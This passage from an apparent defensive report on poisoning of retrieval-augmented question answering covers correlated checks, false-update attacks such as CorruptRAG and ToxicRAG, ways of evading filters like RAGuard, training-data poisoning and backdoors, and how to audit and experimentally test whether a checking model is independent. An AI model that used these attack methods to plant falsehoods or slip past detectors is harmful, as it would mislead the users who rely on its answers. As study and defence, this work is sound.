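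### What honest but obscure sources lose

Any rule that gives less weight to an attacker's new website also gives less weight to an honest new one. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, a page from an unknown site with a similarity of 0.90 to the question scores 0.315. A government page with a similarity of only 0.36 scores higher, at 0.324. If the question is about an obscure dam, the unknown site's page might be a local historian's account with the right year, and the government page might be a general leaflet on dam safety.

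Weighting can even help the attacker when it displaces honest documents with low weights, because planted documents can then move up. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that this happened on the two questions where weighting increased the number of planted documents.

Large and popular sources don't necessarily make up for the loss. Dong and colleagues identified ten bookstores that many others had probably copied. A vote among those ten alone got 58% of the authors right, compared with 71% for all the bookstores. Some of the gap may come from books the ten did not list.

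Ignoring unknown sites may do the most harm when a claim concerns a recent event. If a dam fails an inspection, the first report may come from a resident's blog or a small local paper. A system that ignores unknown sites would reject the invented failure in claim B, but it would also miss a real one until a larger outlet reported it.

Part of this damage is avoidable. A missing track record is very weak evidence about a site, so an unknown site's support should leave a claim's odds roughly unchanged instead of lowering them. RA-RAG can even give a source a negative weight for disagreeing with the majority, which would penalize a specialist who is right about a misprint that everyone else has copied. Negative weights should be reserved for sources that a register or another trusted reference has shown to be wrong.

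An obscure page can also point to evidence that can be checked without trusting the page. If the historian cites a file number at the regulator or a newspaper from the week the dam opened, the system or a human reviewer can look for the original. If the original gives 1962, the page's own weight no longer matters.

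## Combining the checks and deciding what to answer

None of the four options covers every claim, so a defender will usually need more than one and must then combine their verdicts into one answer. Multiplying the verdicts' Bayes factors works only if an attacker who has corrupted one reference is no more likely to have corrupted the next.

### Two agreements from one campaign

Suppose two references both agree with a retrieved claim. Each has a reach probability of 0.3, confirms a true claim 90% of the time, and gives the false answer unaided 5% of the time. One agreement multiplies the odds by 2.7, as before. If the claim is true, both agree with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If it is false, the result depends on how the attacker got to them:

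- If he reached them separately, each agrees with probability 0.335 and both with probability 0.335² ≈ 0.112. The joint factor is 0.81/0.112, or about 7.2.
- If one campaign reaches both or neither, both agree with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05² ≈ 0.302. The joint factor is 0.81/0.302, or about 2.7.

With a shared campaign, neither the extra reference nor a hundred more would add anything, because the factor can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

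Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If s is the probability that the campaign reached both references, then

P(both agree | claim false) = s + 2(r − s)e + (1 − 2r + s)e²

| Chance that the campaign reached both (s) | Two agreements multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| 0.09 (separate) | 7.2 |
| 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 0.30 (always together) | 2.7 |

Every term except s contains the small number e, so the overlap almost entirely determines the result. A defender should therefore choose the next reference for its different route of exposure rather than its brand. A route is a way for planted text to get in, such as a web crawl, an edit to Wikipedia or a false filing with a regulator. A reference that the attacker is more likely to reach can still be the better choice if the route is unrelated. With a reach probability of 0.5 through an unrelated route, the joint factor rises to 4.6,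 while with 0.3 through the same crawl it stays at 2.7. An old model that the attacker cannot have reached brings it to about 48.

Experiments on ordinary mistakes also suggest that using models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to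 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

A better voting formula can't supply the missing evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed, so multiplying the verdicts as if they were independent would have given odds of about 10,000 to 1 instead of the actual 10 to 1. Standard methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the panel's lost accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which makes the test harder than a question about a dam. Both studies measured ordinary mistakes, and poisoning could make agreement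 even less informative.

The defender rarely knows s. A simple and fairly safe rule is to group the references by route, keep the most informative verdict from each group, and multiply only across groups.

### True updates outnumber planted claims

Many retrieved claims will be missing from an older reference because they are newer than it is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 retrieved claims are planted and that a fifth of the other 990, or 198, are true but newer than the reference. If the system treats a claim's absence from the reference as a contradiction, it will flag at least 208 claims, of which only 10, or at most 4.8%, are planted.

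Ignoring silence is not enough, because some updates replace an old value. For example, if the agency that owns a dam has changed directors since 2024, a model from 2024 will confidently name the previous one. The table is based on four assumptions: half of the 198 updates replace an old value, the reference wrongly contradicts 5% (about 40) of the 792 older true claims, all ten planted claims misstate long-settled facts, and the reference contradicts all ten.

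| The system raises an alarm when | Alarms | Planted claims caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference contradicts the claim or doesn't cover it | 248 | 10 | 4% |
| The reference contradicts the claim | 149 | 10 | 7% |
| The reference contradicts a claim about a settled fact | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| A reference with a different route also contradicts it | 11 | 9 | 82% |

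The last row assumes that ordinary errors in the two references are independent, which is optimistic for obscure subjects that both cover poorly. Still, separating settled facts from changeable ones makes a big difference and takes very little effort.

The proportions in real search results may be similar. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had trained annotators read the Google results for 458 queries. Sources disagreed on 62 queries because some were outdated, and on only 5 because one was wrong or misleading. One such source gave the date of a television season's last episode as the season's release date, which looks more like a slip than an attack. The researchers chose the queries partly because they expected conflicts, so these rates may not hold for ordinary searches, and the proportions could be completely different for a subject under attack.

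A single event can also change many facts at once. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a set of test questions about one such event, Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. A reference from 2024 would contradict accurate pages about many wards. A sudden cluster of contradictions can therefore result from a change in the law as easily as from an attack.

### Falsehoods presented as updates

If a system allows for facts changing over time, an attacker can present a falsehood as an update. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, plants a single text that describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. It succeeded 84–98% of the time, depending on the model, the question set and the version of the attack. Adding correct texts to the prompt cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG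 still succeeded about 80% of the time, probably because its text already describes the correct answer as outdated.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the same idea as a story. The planted document states that the old answer was once standard, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. Planting one such document per question succeeded 61–91% of the time across four models and three question sets. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), each result comes from a single run of 100 questions, and Lu and colleagues tested no defenses. CorruptRAG succeeded only 28–77% of the time in their setup, so none of these rates should be taken as typical.

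An apparent update to a settled fact is a warning sign, because a fact such as a dam's completion year cannot go out of date. Historians can correct the year, but a real correction leaves a record, such as a revised entry at the regulator, and the system should look for that record.

There is no such clue for facts that can change, because an honest report of a change also describes the old answer as outdated. Only evidence from outside the page can distinguish an honest report from a false one.

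### Sorting facts and handling dates

The system must therefore decide what kind of fact a question concerns before it reads the retrieved pages, because an attacker could use those pages to control the decision. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) labeled questions by whether their answers change, and its labeling gives a workable rule. Its annotators usually treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20–30 years, and they counted nearly all dates of historical events as permanent. They made exceptions for facts in fields where discoveries are common, such as which known star is the largest. A defender can write a list of settled relations (year completed, birthplace, author) and treat everything else as recent.

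For recent facts, a program should handle as much of the date checking as possible. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) showed models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page and asked about the later date. Both versions carried correct revision dates, and their collection dates were a day apart. Swapping only the collection dates lowered accuracy by 37.6–51.4 percentage points in five open models, and telling the models to ignore those dates barely helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, but a program that compares revision dates avoids the problem entirely.

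The program should then remove superseded versions from the prompt. *BlindToChange* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that outdated documents worsen answers even when the current ones are alongside them. When the system asks a current model about a fact that can change, it should also put the date in the question. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that when open models preferred an outdated answer despite having learned the newer one, starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of cases.

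### Setting thresholds by harm

After the checks, the system can state an answer, state it and disclose the conflict, seek fresh primary evidence, or abstain. The right choice depends on the probability p that the answer is correct and on the harm each kind of error would do.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to grade the harm, adapted from the regulation of medical software. Stakes are high when a text reaches a specific audience through an official or professional channel, so that people act on it as if someone had checked it. They are low when any harm depends on what an unspecified reader later decides to do.

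The table gives made-up costs for two cases. All other outcomes cost nothing.

| Outcome | A curious reader asks when the dam was completed | A town official asks whether the dam failed its inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The system states a false answer | 10 | 50 |
| It shows the conflict, and the answer is true | 1 | 10 |
| It shows the conflict, and the answer is false | 3 | 10 |
| It abstains, and the answer is true | 4 | 100 |

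If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the reader's expected loss is 10(1 − p) when the model states the answer, p + 3(1 − p) when it shows the conflict, and 4p when it abstains. To minimize this loss, the model should state the answer if p is above 0.875, show the conflict if p is between 0.5 and 0.875, and abstain if p is below 0.5.

For the official, the three expected losses are 50(1 − p), 10 and 100p. The system should state that the dam failed if p is above 0.8, report the claim as unconfirmed if p is between 0.1 and 0.8, and leave it out if p is below 0.1. Raising the stakes lowers the probability at which the system should mention the claim, because omitting a real failure is the worst outcome in the table. A rule to abstain whenever the stakes are high would therefore give the wrong answer in this case.

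The same losses determine when fresh evidence is worth getting. At p = 0.7, the reader's best option has an expected loss of 1.6, so even a check that settled the matter could save no more than 1.6. At p = 0.5, the official's best option has an expected loss of 10. If phoning the regulator counts as a loss of 5, the call is worth making for the official but not for the reader.

### Showing the conflict

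Developers can't rely on a model to mention a conflict unprompted. Luo and colleagues gave five leading models documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably gotten right. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses pointed out the contradiction. In realistic writing tasks based on the documents, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Gemini and the two open models in the study noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the multiple-choice justifications a user would see. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so a plain instruction to point out conflicts might improve these figures.

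Giving the model the checking program's verdict is safer than asking the model to reach its own. When Cattan and colleagues told models the true type of conflict, the share of appropriate responses rose by about 24 percentage points on average. Asking the models to identify the type themselves before answering raised it by only 9 points, and the best model identified the type correctly 65.3% of the time.

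How the system should respond depends on why the sources disagree. If a source is merely out of date, the system should give the newest answer and may mention the older one. If a source is wrong, the system should leave it out, because trying to reconcile the two answers would make the false one seem more credible than it is. When the checks leave real doubt, the reply can start with the better-supported answer and its source, then mention the other answer and explain why it remains unconfirmed.

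### The procedure, applied to both dam claims

1. Classify the question as settled or recent without reading the retrieved pages. If in doubt, treat it as recent.
2. Date the claim by the earliest copy that an outside crawler stored.
3. Choose references with different routes. For a settled fact, use models and register editions from before that date. For a recent one, start with whoever would hold the original record, then look for reports with separate origins.
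4. Count one verdict per route, treat silence as no evidence, and update the odds.
5. Compare the result with the thresholds for this use.

Claim A gives the dam's completion year as 1971. Completion years are on the settled list, and the earliest stored copy of the claim dates from March 2025. Suppose the claim starts with even odds of being true. A well-informed model from 2024 gives 1962, which divides those odds by 8.8. The 2018 edition of the dam register also gives 1962, which divides the odds again by about 10.

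The old model may have learned the year from the register, so it is safer to count only the register. That leaves a 9% chance that 1971 is right, compared with about 1% if both are counted. An independent error in either reference would be unlikely to produce the same wrong year, so 1962 clears the reader's 87.5% threshold under either count, and the system states it. If the old model had no answer and the register marked its year as an estimate, the odds of 1971 would fall only by a factor of 2.5. The probability of 1962 would then be at most about 71%, and the system should show both years.

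Claim B, the failed inspection in 2026, is too recent for the old model or the latest register edition to cover, and newer models could only repeat online reports. Four websites carry the story, but none cites an original document and all four appeared in the same week, so the system counts them as one unknown source and does not change the odds.

If half of such reports turn out to be true, p is 0.5. The system tells the official that several websites report a failed inspection, that it has found no original record, and that the regulator can confirm or deny the failure. It also sends the question to a person who can call the regulator. A reliable denial that divided the odds by at least 10 would lower p to 9% or less, and the system would drop the story.

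The attacker still partly succeeds here, because the official has heard the rumor. The starting probability therefore matters a lot. If only one in twenty such reports were true, p would start at 0.05 and the system would leave the story out until someone confirmed it. A defender should estimate this rate from past reports of the same kind and lower it during a campaign.

### Cheap checks first

Running every check on every question would be wasteful. A sensible order is:

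1. Look up the value in a stored register or an old encyclopedia copy, which needs no model call if the values are simple.
2. Ask an old model closed-book, or reuse its stored answer.
3. If the claim is consequential and still uncertain, ask models from other developers or trace the sources behind the retrieved pages.
4. Ask a person to obtain the original record.

Suppose lookups settle 300 of 1,000 questions. The other 700 go to the old model in three wordings each, which takes 2,100 calls and settles 60% of those questions. Of the 280 that remain, one in ten is consequential, and those 28 go to three more models in three wordings each, which adds 252 calls. The total is about 2.4 calls per question. Asking all four models every question in three wordings would take 12 calls per question.

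If the system stops as soon as a claim matches any reference, a planted claim that has also reached the easiest reference to consult will never be checked against a better one. The system should stop at a match only if the reference has a reach probability near zero, such as an edition from before the campaign. It should never stop checking a consequential claim because the claim matches a current model's answer. Urgent claims, such as a failed inspection, should go straight to a person while the easier checks run.

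| Option | What must be true for independence | Claims it covers | Extra calls or upkeep | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the claim appeared | Its training text, including any later tuning, ends before the campaign began | Settled facts that were public before its cutoff | About three short calls per question, plus storage for old weights | It doesn't know obscure facts and contradicts true updates |
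| Models from other developers | The campaign missed their training data or failed to change their answers, and they answer closed-book with search off | Widely known facts, including some fairly recent ones | About three short calls per model | Several models repeat the same falsehood |
| Curated reference corpus | Its maintainers don't take the fact from the open web, or the copy predates the campaign | Only the subjects and fields it records, up to its edition date | Often no model call, but licenses, maintenance and expert review | The entry is missing, out of date or copied from the attacker's pages |
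| Sources weighted by provenance | The supporting sources have separate origins, and the attacker controls none of them | Recent events and obscure subjects | Roughly one call per source, plus regular scoring of sources | Coordinated sites count as several witnesses, or a trusted site repeats the claim |

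## Testing whether a check is independent

Suppose a vendor sells a question-answering system and claims that a separate model independently checks every answer. A buyer can audit the documents to see whether an attacker's text had a route into the checking model. An experiment can also measure how often planted text gets through such a route, but only in models the tester can train.

### The documentary audit

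The buyer should ask the same questions about every reference the system uses.

| Question | Good evidence | Treat the answer as unknown if |
|---|---|---|
| When does the training text end, including text for later tuning? | A release date or file hash from before the campaign | The developer gives a cutoff for only the first stage of training |
| Which crawls, datasets and filters did the developer use? | Named releases, or the text itself | The developer says only "publicly available data" |
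| Did other models write any of the training text? | The names and dates of those models | The developer mentions "synthetic data" without naming a model |
| How old is each copy of a reference corpus? | A published checksum or an outside archive's copy | The operator knows only when it downloaded the files |
| Who can change an entry, and who reviews the change? | Editing rules and a revision history | Entries have no history |
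| What does the reference see during a check? | Logs showing a closed-book question with search off | The provider's product may search the web by itself |

If the buyer can't tell whether an attacker could reach the reference and the answering model by the same route, the buyer should assume so and count their agreement as one verdict, even though the uncertainty doesn't prove that the attacker reached the reference.

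Having different developers is weak evidence that two models learned from different data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) and *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) trained separate families of models at different universities. Both relied mainly or entirely on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered version of Common Crawl, so a planted page that passed the filter could have reached both families.

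Good documentation can reveal deliberately planted text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, discloses that the model's training data includes synthetic examples for research on poisoning and memorization. These include 50 conversations, each appearing twice, that the developers designed to teach only harmless behavior.

Suppose the vendor's checking model comes from another company, has a cutoff of June 2025, and learned from unnamed web data. The attacker began publishing the dam's false completion year in March 2025, so the buyer has to assume it reached this model too, and the vendor's claim of independence is unproven. The attacker invented the inspection failure in 2026, after the cutoff, so the model is independent on that point. But it can't help check the report, because it wouldn't know about a real failure either.

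### A closed experiment

A tester can measure how often planted text gets past the check by training small models on text that never leaves the laboratory. The claims should concern invented subjects, like the made-up events in *FictionalQA* (2025), so they can't mislead anyone or conflict with what the models learned elsewhere. The tester can imitate claim A by inventing a dam, writing accurate pages that date it to 1962, and adding planted pages that date it to 1971. The tester can imitate claim B by planting reports of an event that the accurate pages never mention.

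The tester then assigns the claims to five groups at random. The table shows the version for claims like A.

| Group | Training text | Retrieval index | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in both | True and false pages | True and false pages | The coordinated attack |
| Planted in the index only | True pages | True and false pages | The attack in most existing studies |
| Planted in training only | True and false pages | True pages | Whether poisoned models reject accurate pages |
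| Clean control | True pages | True pages | Ordinary errors |
| True update | Old value | New value | False alarms about real changes |

The number of planted pages should vary too. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so they could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself.

Next, the tester trains reference models that share none, half or all of the answering model's training documents. The tester should choose at random which planted pages fall into the shared part. Keeping the overlap small may give little protection. If 16 pages carry a claim and a reference model shares a random tenth of the documents, it has an 81% chance of receiving at least one of those pages. One page may not be enough to change its answer, so the tester has to measure the answers as well as the overlap.

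Each model also needs a clean twin that learns from the same text without the planted pages. If a reference affirms a share p of the planted claims and its twin affirms a share *e*, the earlier formula gives

r = (p − e) / (1 − e)

For example, if the reference affirms 30 of 100 planted claims and the twin affirms 5, r is about 0.26. Because two clean models also sometimes give different answers, Tian and Rizoiu trained a second clean model with a different random seed and subtracted the disagreement between the two clean models from the apparent effect of the false text.

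The design needs seven models to cover one answering model, three levels of overlap and the necessary twins, or 21 models with three random seeds. At about $4,000 each, the earlier estimate for a DatedGPT model, all 21 would cost about $84,000.

Testing many claims in one training run avoids the need for a separate run for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten unrelated experiments into one run of 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the text. To check whether the experiments affected each other, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interactions, but they warn that experiments aimed at similar behavior may interact. A model trained on a hundred false completion years for dams might learn that dams' dates are unreliable, so the claims should cover varied subjects.

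The resulting rates are more useful for comparing references than for predicting what a commercial model will do. In Wei and colleagues' tests, larger models memorized text after fewer repetitions, but training on more text weakened memorization, so scaling up both could raise or lower it. The final model did not memorize text inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized text inserted in the last quarter better than text spread throughout. A poisoning campaign may therefore do more damage when a developer adds recent web text at the end of training.

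The experiment also skips crawling and filtering. The tester would have to estimate those stages separately, for instance with Graf and colleagues' HALFLIFE method.

### Reporting five results separately

The tester should report:

- joint exposure, the share of planted claims that both the answering model and the reference affirm closed-book because of the planted text
- attack success, the share of targeted questions on which the whole system gives the false answer
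- false alarms, the share of true claims, including recent updates, that the system rejects
- coverage, the share of questions on which the reference has anything to say
- abstention, the share of questions that the system declines to answer

Joint exposure estimates s, the chance that one campaign reached both, which a defender can rarely learn any other way. The other four measures keep a vendor from hiding a weakness behind a good score, such as the attack success rate of zero that a system gets by declining every question.

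*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested TrustRAG's filter against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The filter removed 94% of the planted texts but also 55% of the clean ones, and the system answered only 56% of the questions correctly. TrustRAG competes with the paper's own defense, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the catch rate alone would have made the filter look excellent. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defense used.

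The tester should also question the reference in the same form that the system will use. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a small model trained on false capitals still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the false training switched the final choice from the true capital to the false one. In those cases, the training had nearly erased the model's preference for the true capital. The tester could detect such a shift by recording the probabilities of both answers, but not from a pass-or-fail score.

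### Why benchmark accuracy is no substitute

A high score on a general benchmark is almost no evidence of independence, because the benchmark is unlikely to include questions about the planted claims. Tian and Rizoiu gave the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on false statements about capitals. It scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than a version trained on matching true statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet in their main experiment, described earlier, such training made models nearly always prefer the false capital when asked directly.

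The poisoned model scored 4.39 points below the original, but the matched control, trained on the true statements, lost nearly as much. Without that control, a tester could have mistaken a side effect of ordinary further training for a sign of poisoning.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's results are similar. They planted a backdoor that made their model leak its prompt, yet it scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

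### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a reference affirms none of 100 planted claims. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table assumes that the reference confirms 90% of true claims. Dividing 0.9 by the upper limit gives a cautious estimate of how much an agreement should multiply the odds that a claim is true.

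| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Agreement multiplies the odds by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.5 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 90 |

Eleven of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed used 100 target questions per dataset, so even a perfect result on one dataset would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

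These limits apply only if each trial can fail separately. If a tester plants one claim and asks about it in 100 wordings, the answers depend mostly on whether the reference learned that claim. If it didn't, all 100 answers will probably be right, but they should count as one trial, and the upper limit after one trial is 95%. Using several wordings still helps show whether the reference learned the claim. Churina and colleagues found that the same exposure affected some claims more than others, which is another reason to plant many claims.

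For cases in between, the formula for the effective number of models also works for answers. With m wordings per claim and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same claim,

effective trials = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Testing ten claims in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.8 between wordings of the same claim, gives about as much information as 12 independent trials. If none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

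Answers can also cluster by training run. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false bushfire posts three times with different seeds, and the resulting models asserted arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. The variance of these counts is about three times what independent answers would produce, so the 36 answers carry only as much information as about 12 independent ones (calculated). Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the counts differ enough to show that one run isn't enough.

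The same problem arises if all 100 claims enter through one website. A single filter setting could remove every planted page, so the tester would learn about only one filter decision. The tester should therefore vary the routes and report how many runs and routes the result covers. If no claim gets through in three independent runs, the chance of one getting through in a future run could still be as high as 63%.

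### What an adaptive test should assume

An attacker who knows about a check will plan around it. An adaptive test should therefore assume that the attacker:

- knows how the system works, including its references, their cutoff dates, its thresholds and the order of its checks
- can question the system and learn from its answers
- chooses the wording, timing and place of publication, within a budget that the tester fixes in advance
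- can publish text that developers may later use for training

The attacker should not be able to change a model or archived copy that predates the campaign. The audit has to support any other limit on the attacker. The tester should develop the attack on one set of claims and report results on another.

Kumar and Sahaym make most of these assumptions. Their attacker knows the algorithm and thresholds and can find out whether a document got past the filter. Under these conditions, 97.7% of the planted documents got past a detector Kumar and Sahaym had built. TriShieldRAG also gave no measurable protection against an adaptive attacker in the tests described earlier.

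Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker cannot alter a model's weights. That assumption is reasonable for testing a document filter, but not for testing a check that relies on a model's knowledge, because an attacker can change the weights indirectly by publishing text that the developer trains on.

### RAGuard's two adaptive tests

RAGuard, a defense that Cheng and colleagues proposed in October 2025, illustrates a narrower standard. It retrieves three times as many texts as usual and then removes suspicious ones. It splits each text in half, measures the perplexity of each half, and removes the text if the two values differ too much or either is unusually high. It also removes texts that resemble the question too closely.

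Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on planted texts that had been reworded to look ordinary. It caught 92–96% of the texts that GPT-4 reworded, across five datasets, and 98–99% of those that people rewrote by hand.

These attacks may not have been very strong. On all five datasets, RAGuard caught more of the hand-rewritten texts than of the original PoisonedRAG texts, so an attacker who could see the results would have kept the originals. Kumar and Sahaym later built their own version of RAGuard and removed only the copied target question from PoisonedRAG's texts. Their version then missed 76% of the texts, up from 19%, and the retriever still returned 93% of the altered texts.

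Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that multiplies the miss rates of the three filters, as if they failed independently. Two of the filters use the same pair of perplexity scores, so this assumption needs testing. On Natural Questions, the perplexity filters alone missed 10.7% of planted texts and the similarity filter alone missed 30.5%. If these failures were independent, 3.3% of planted texts would get past both kinds of filter. The full system missed 3.8%. On two other datasets, it missed fewer than independence would predict. Assuming independence therefore understated the miss rate only slightly, if at all, for this attack, but it could understate it more if an attacker targeted both kinds of filter together.

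Even a much stronger rewording test would not show whether the attacker had reached the model's parametric knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' attacker writes only to the retrieval database, and RAGuard's filters never query a model for what it knows about the claim. That scope is reasonable for a text filter, but a vendor can't use such a result to show that a check is independent. To test independence, the tester has to change both what the reference learned and the wording of the retrieved page.

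### The state of direct evidence

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that poisoned both pretraining and retrieval and then checked claims against an outside reference. One may exist, since the searches did not cover every journal or conference, but the gap is unsurprising given how the problem is usually defined. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines data poisoning in RAG as adding documents to the knowledge base without modifying the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, states that a planted document must override the model's prior knowledge, which assumes that this knowledge contradicts the document.

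Experiments often make the same assumption. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) measures how often false documents override a model's knowledge, but only on questions that the model first answered correctly without documents. This would exclude any question for which training had already taught the model the false answer.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) includes models with wrong beliefs. It gave models conflicting evidence in two languages, and accuracy was lowest when their memory was wrong in both languages. This supports the concern about poisoned knowledge, although the errors were natural rather than planted. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. planted text in pretraining data, but they tested the models without retrieval.

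The closest experiment is in *ConflictBank*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who took facts from Wikidata, wrote evidence for true and false versions, and further trained open models on mixtures of the true and false evidence. When a third of the evidence was false, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% for one model and 37.6% for another when they answered without documents.

Su and colleagues then added evidence to the prompt before the question. When given a correct document, the models returned to their original performance, no matter how much false text they had trained on. This suggests that a poisoned model can still correctly read a clean entry from a curated reference corpus. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and the models had no conflicting document to consider.

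False evidence had the opposite effect. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, a single false document produced the false answer 97.5% of the time before the false training and 98.4% afterward, so training could hardly make things worse. When the model was given a true document followed by a false one, the rate rose from 77.5% to 82.1%. This second result is closer to real retrieval, where accurate and planted pages often appear together. It suggests that poisoning both the model and the documents does somewhat more damage than poisoning the documents alone.

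Su and colleagues studied how models handle conflicting knowledge, so their experiment had no attacker trying to get pages retrieved, no defense and no separate reference. The separate reference is the most important missing part. A model that had never seen the false statements, along with a fixed rule for using its answers, would supply it.
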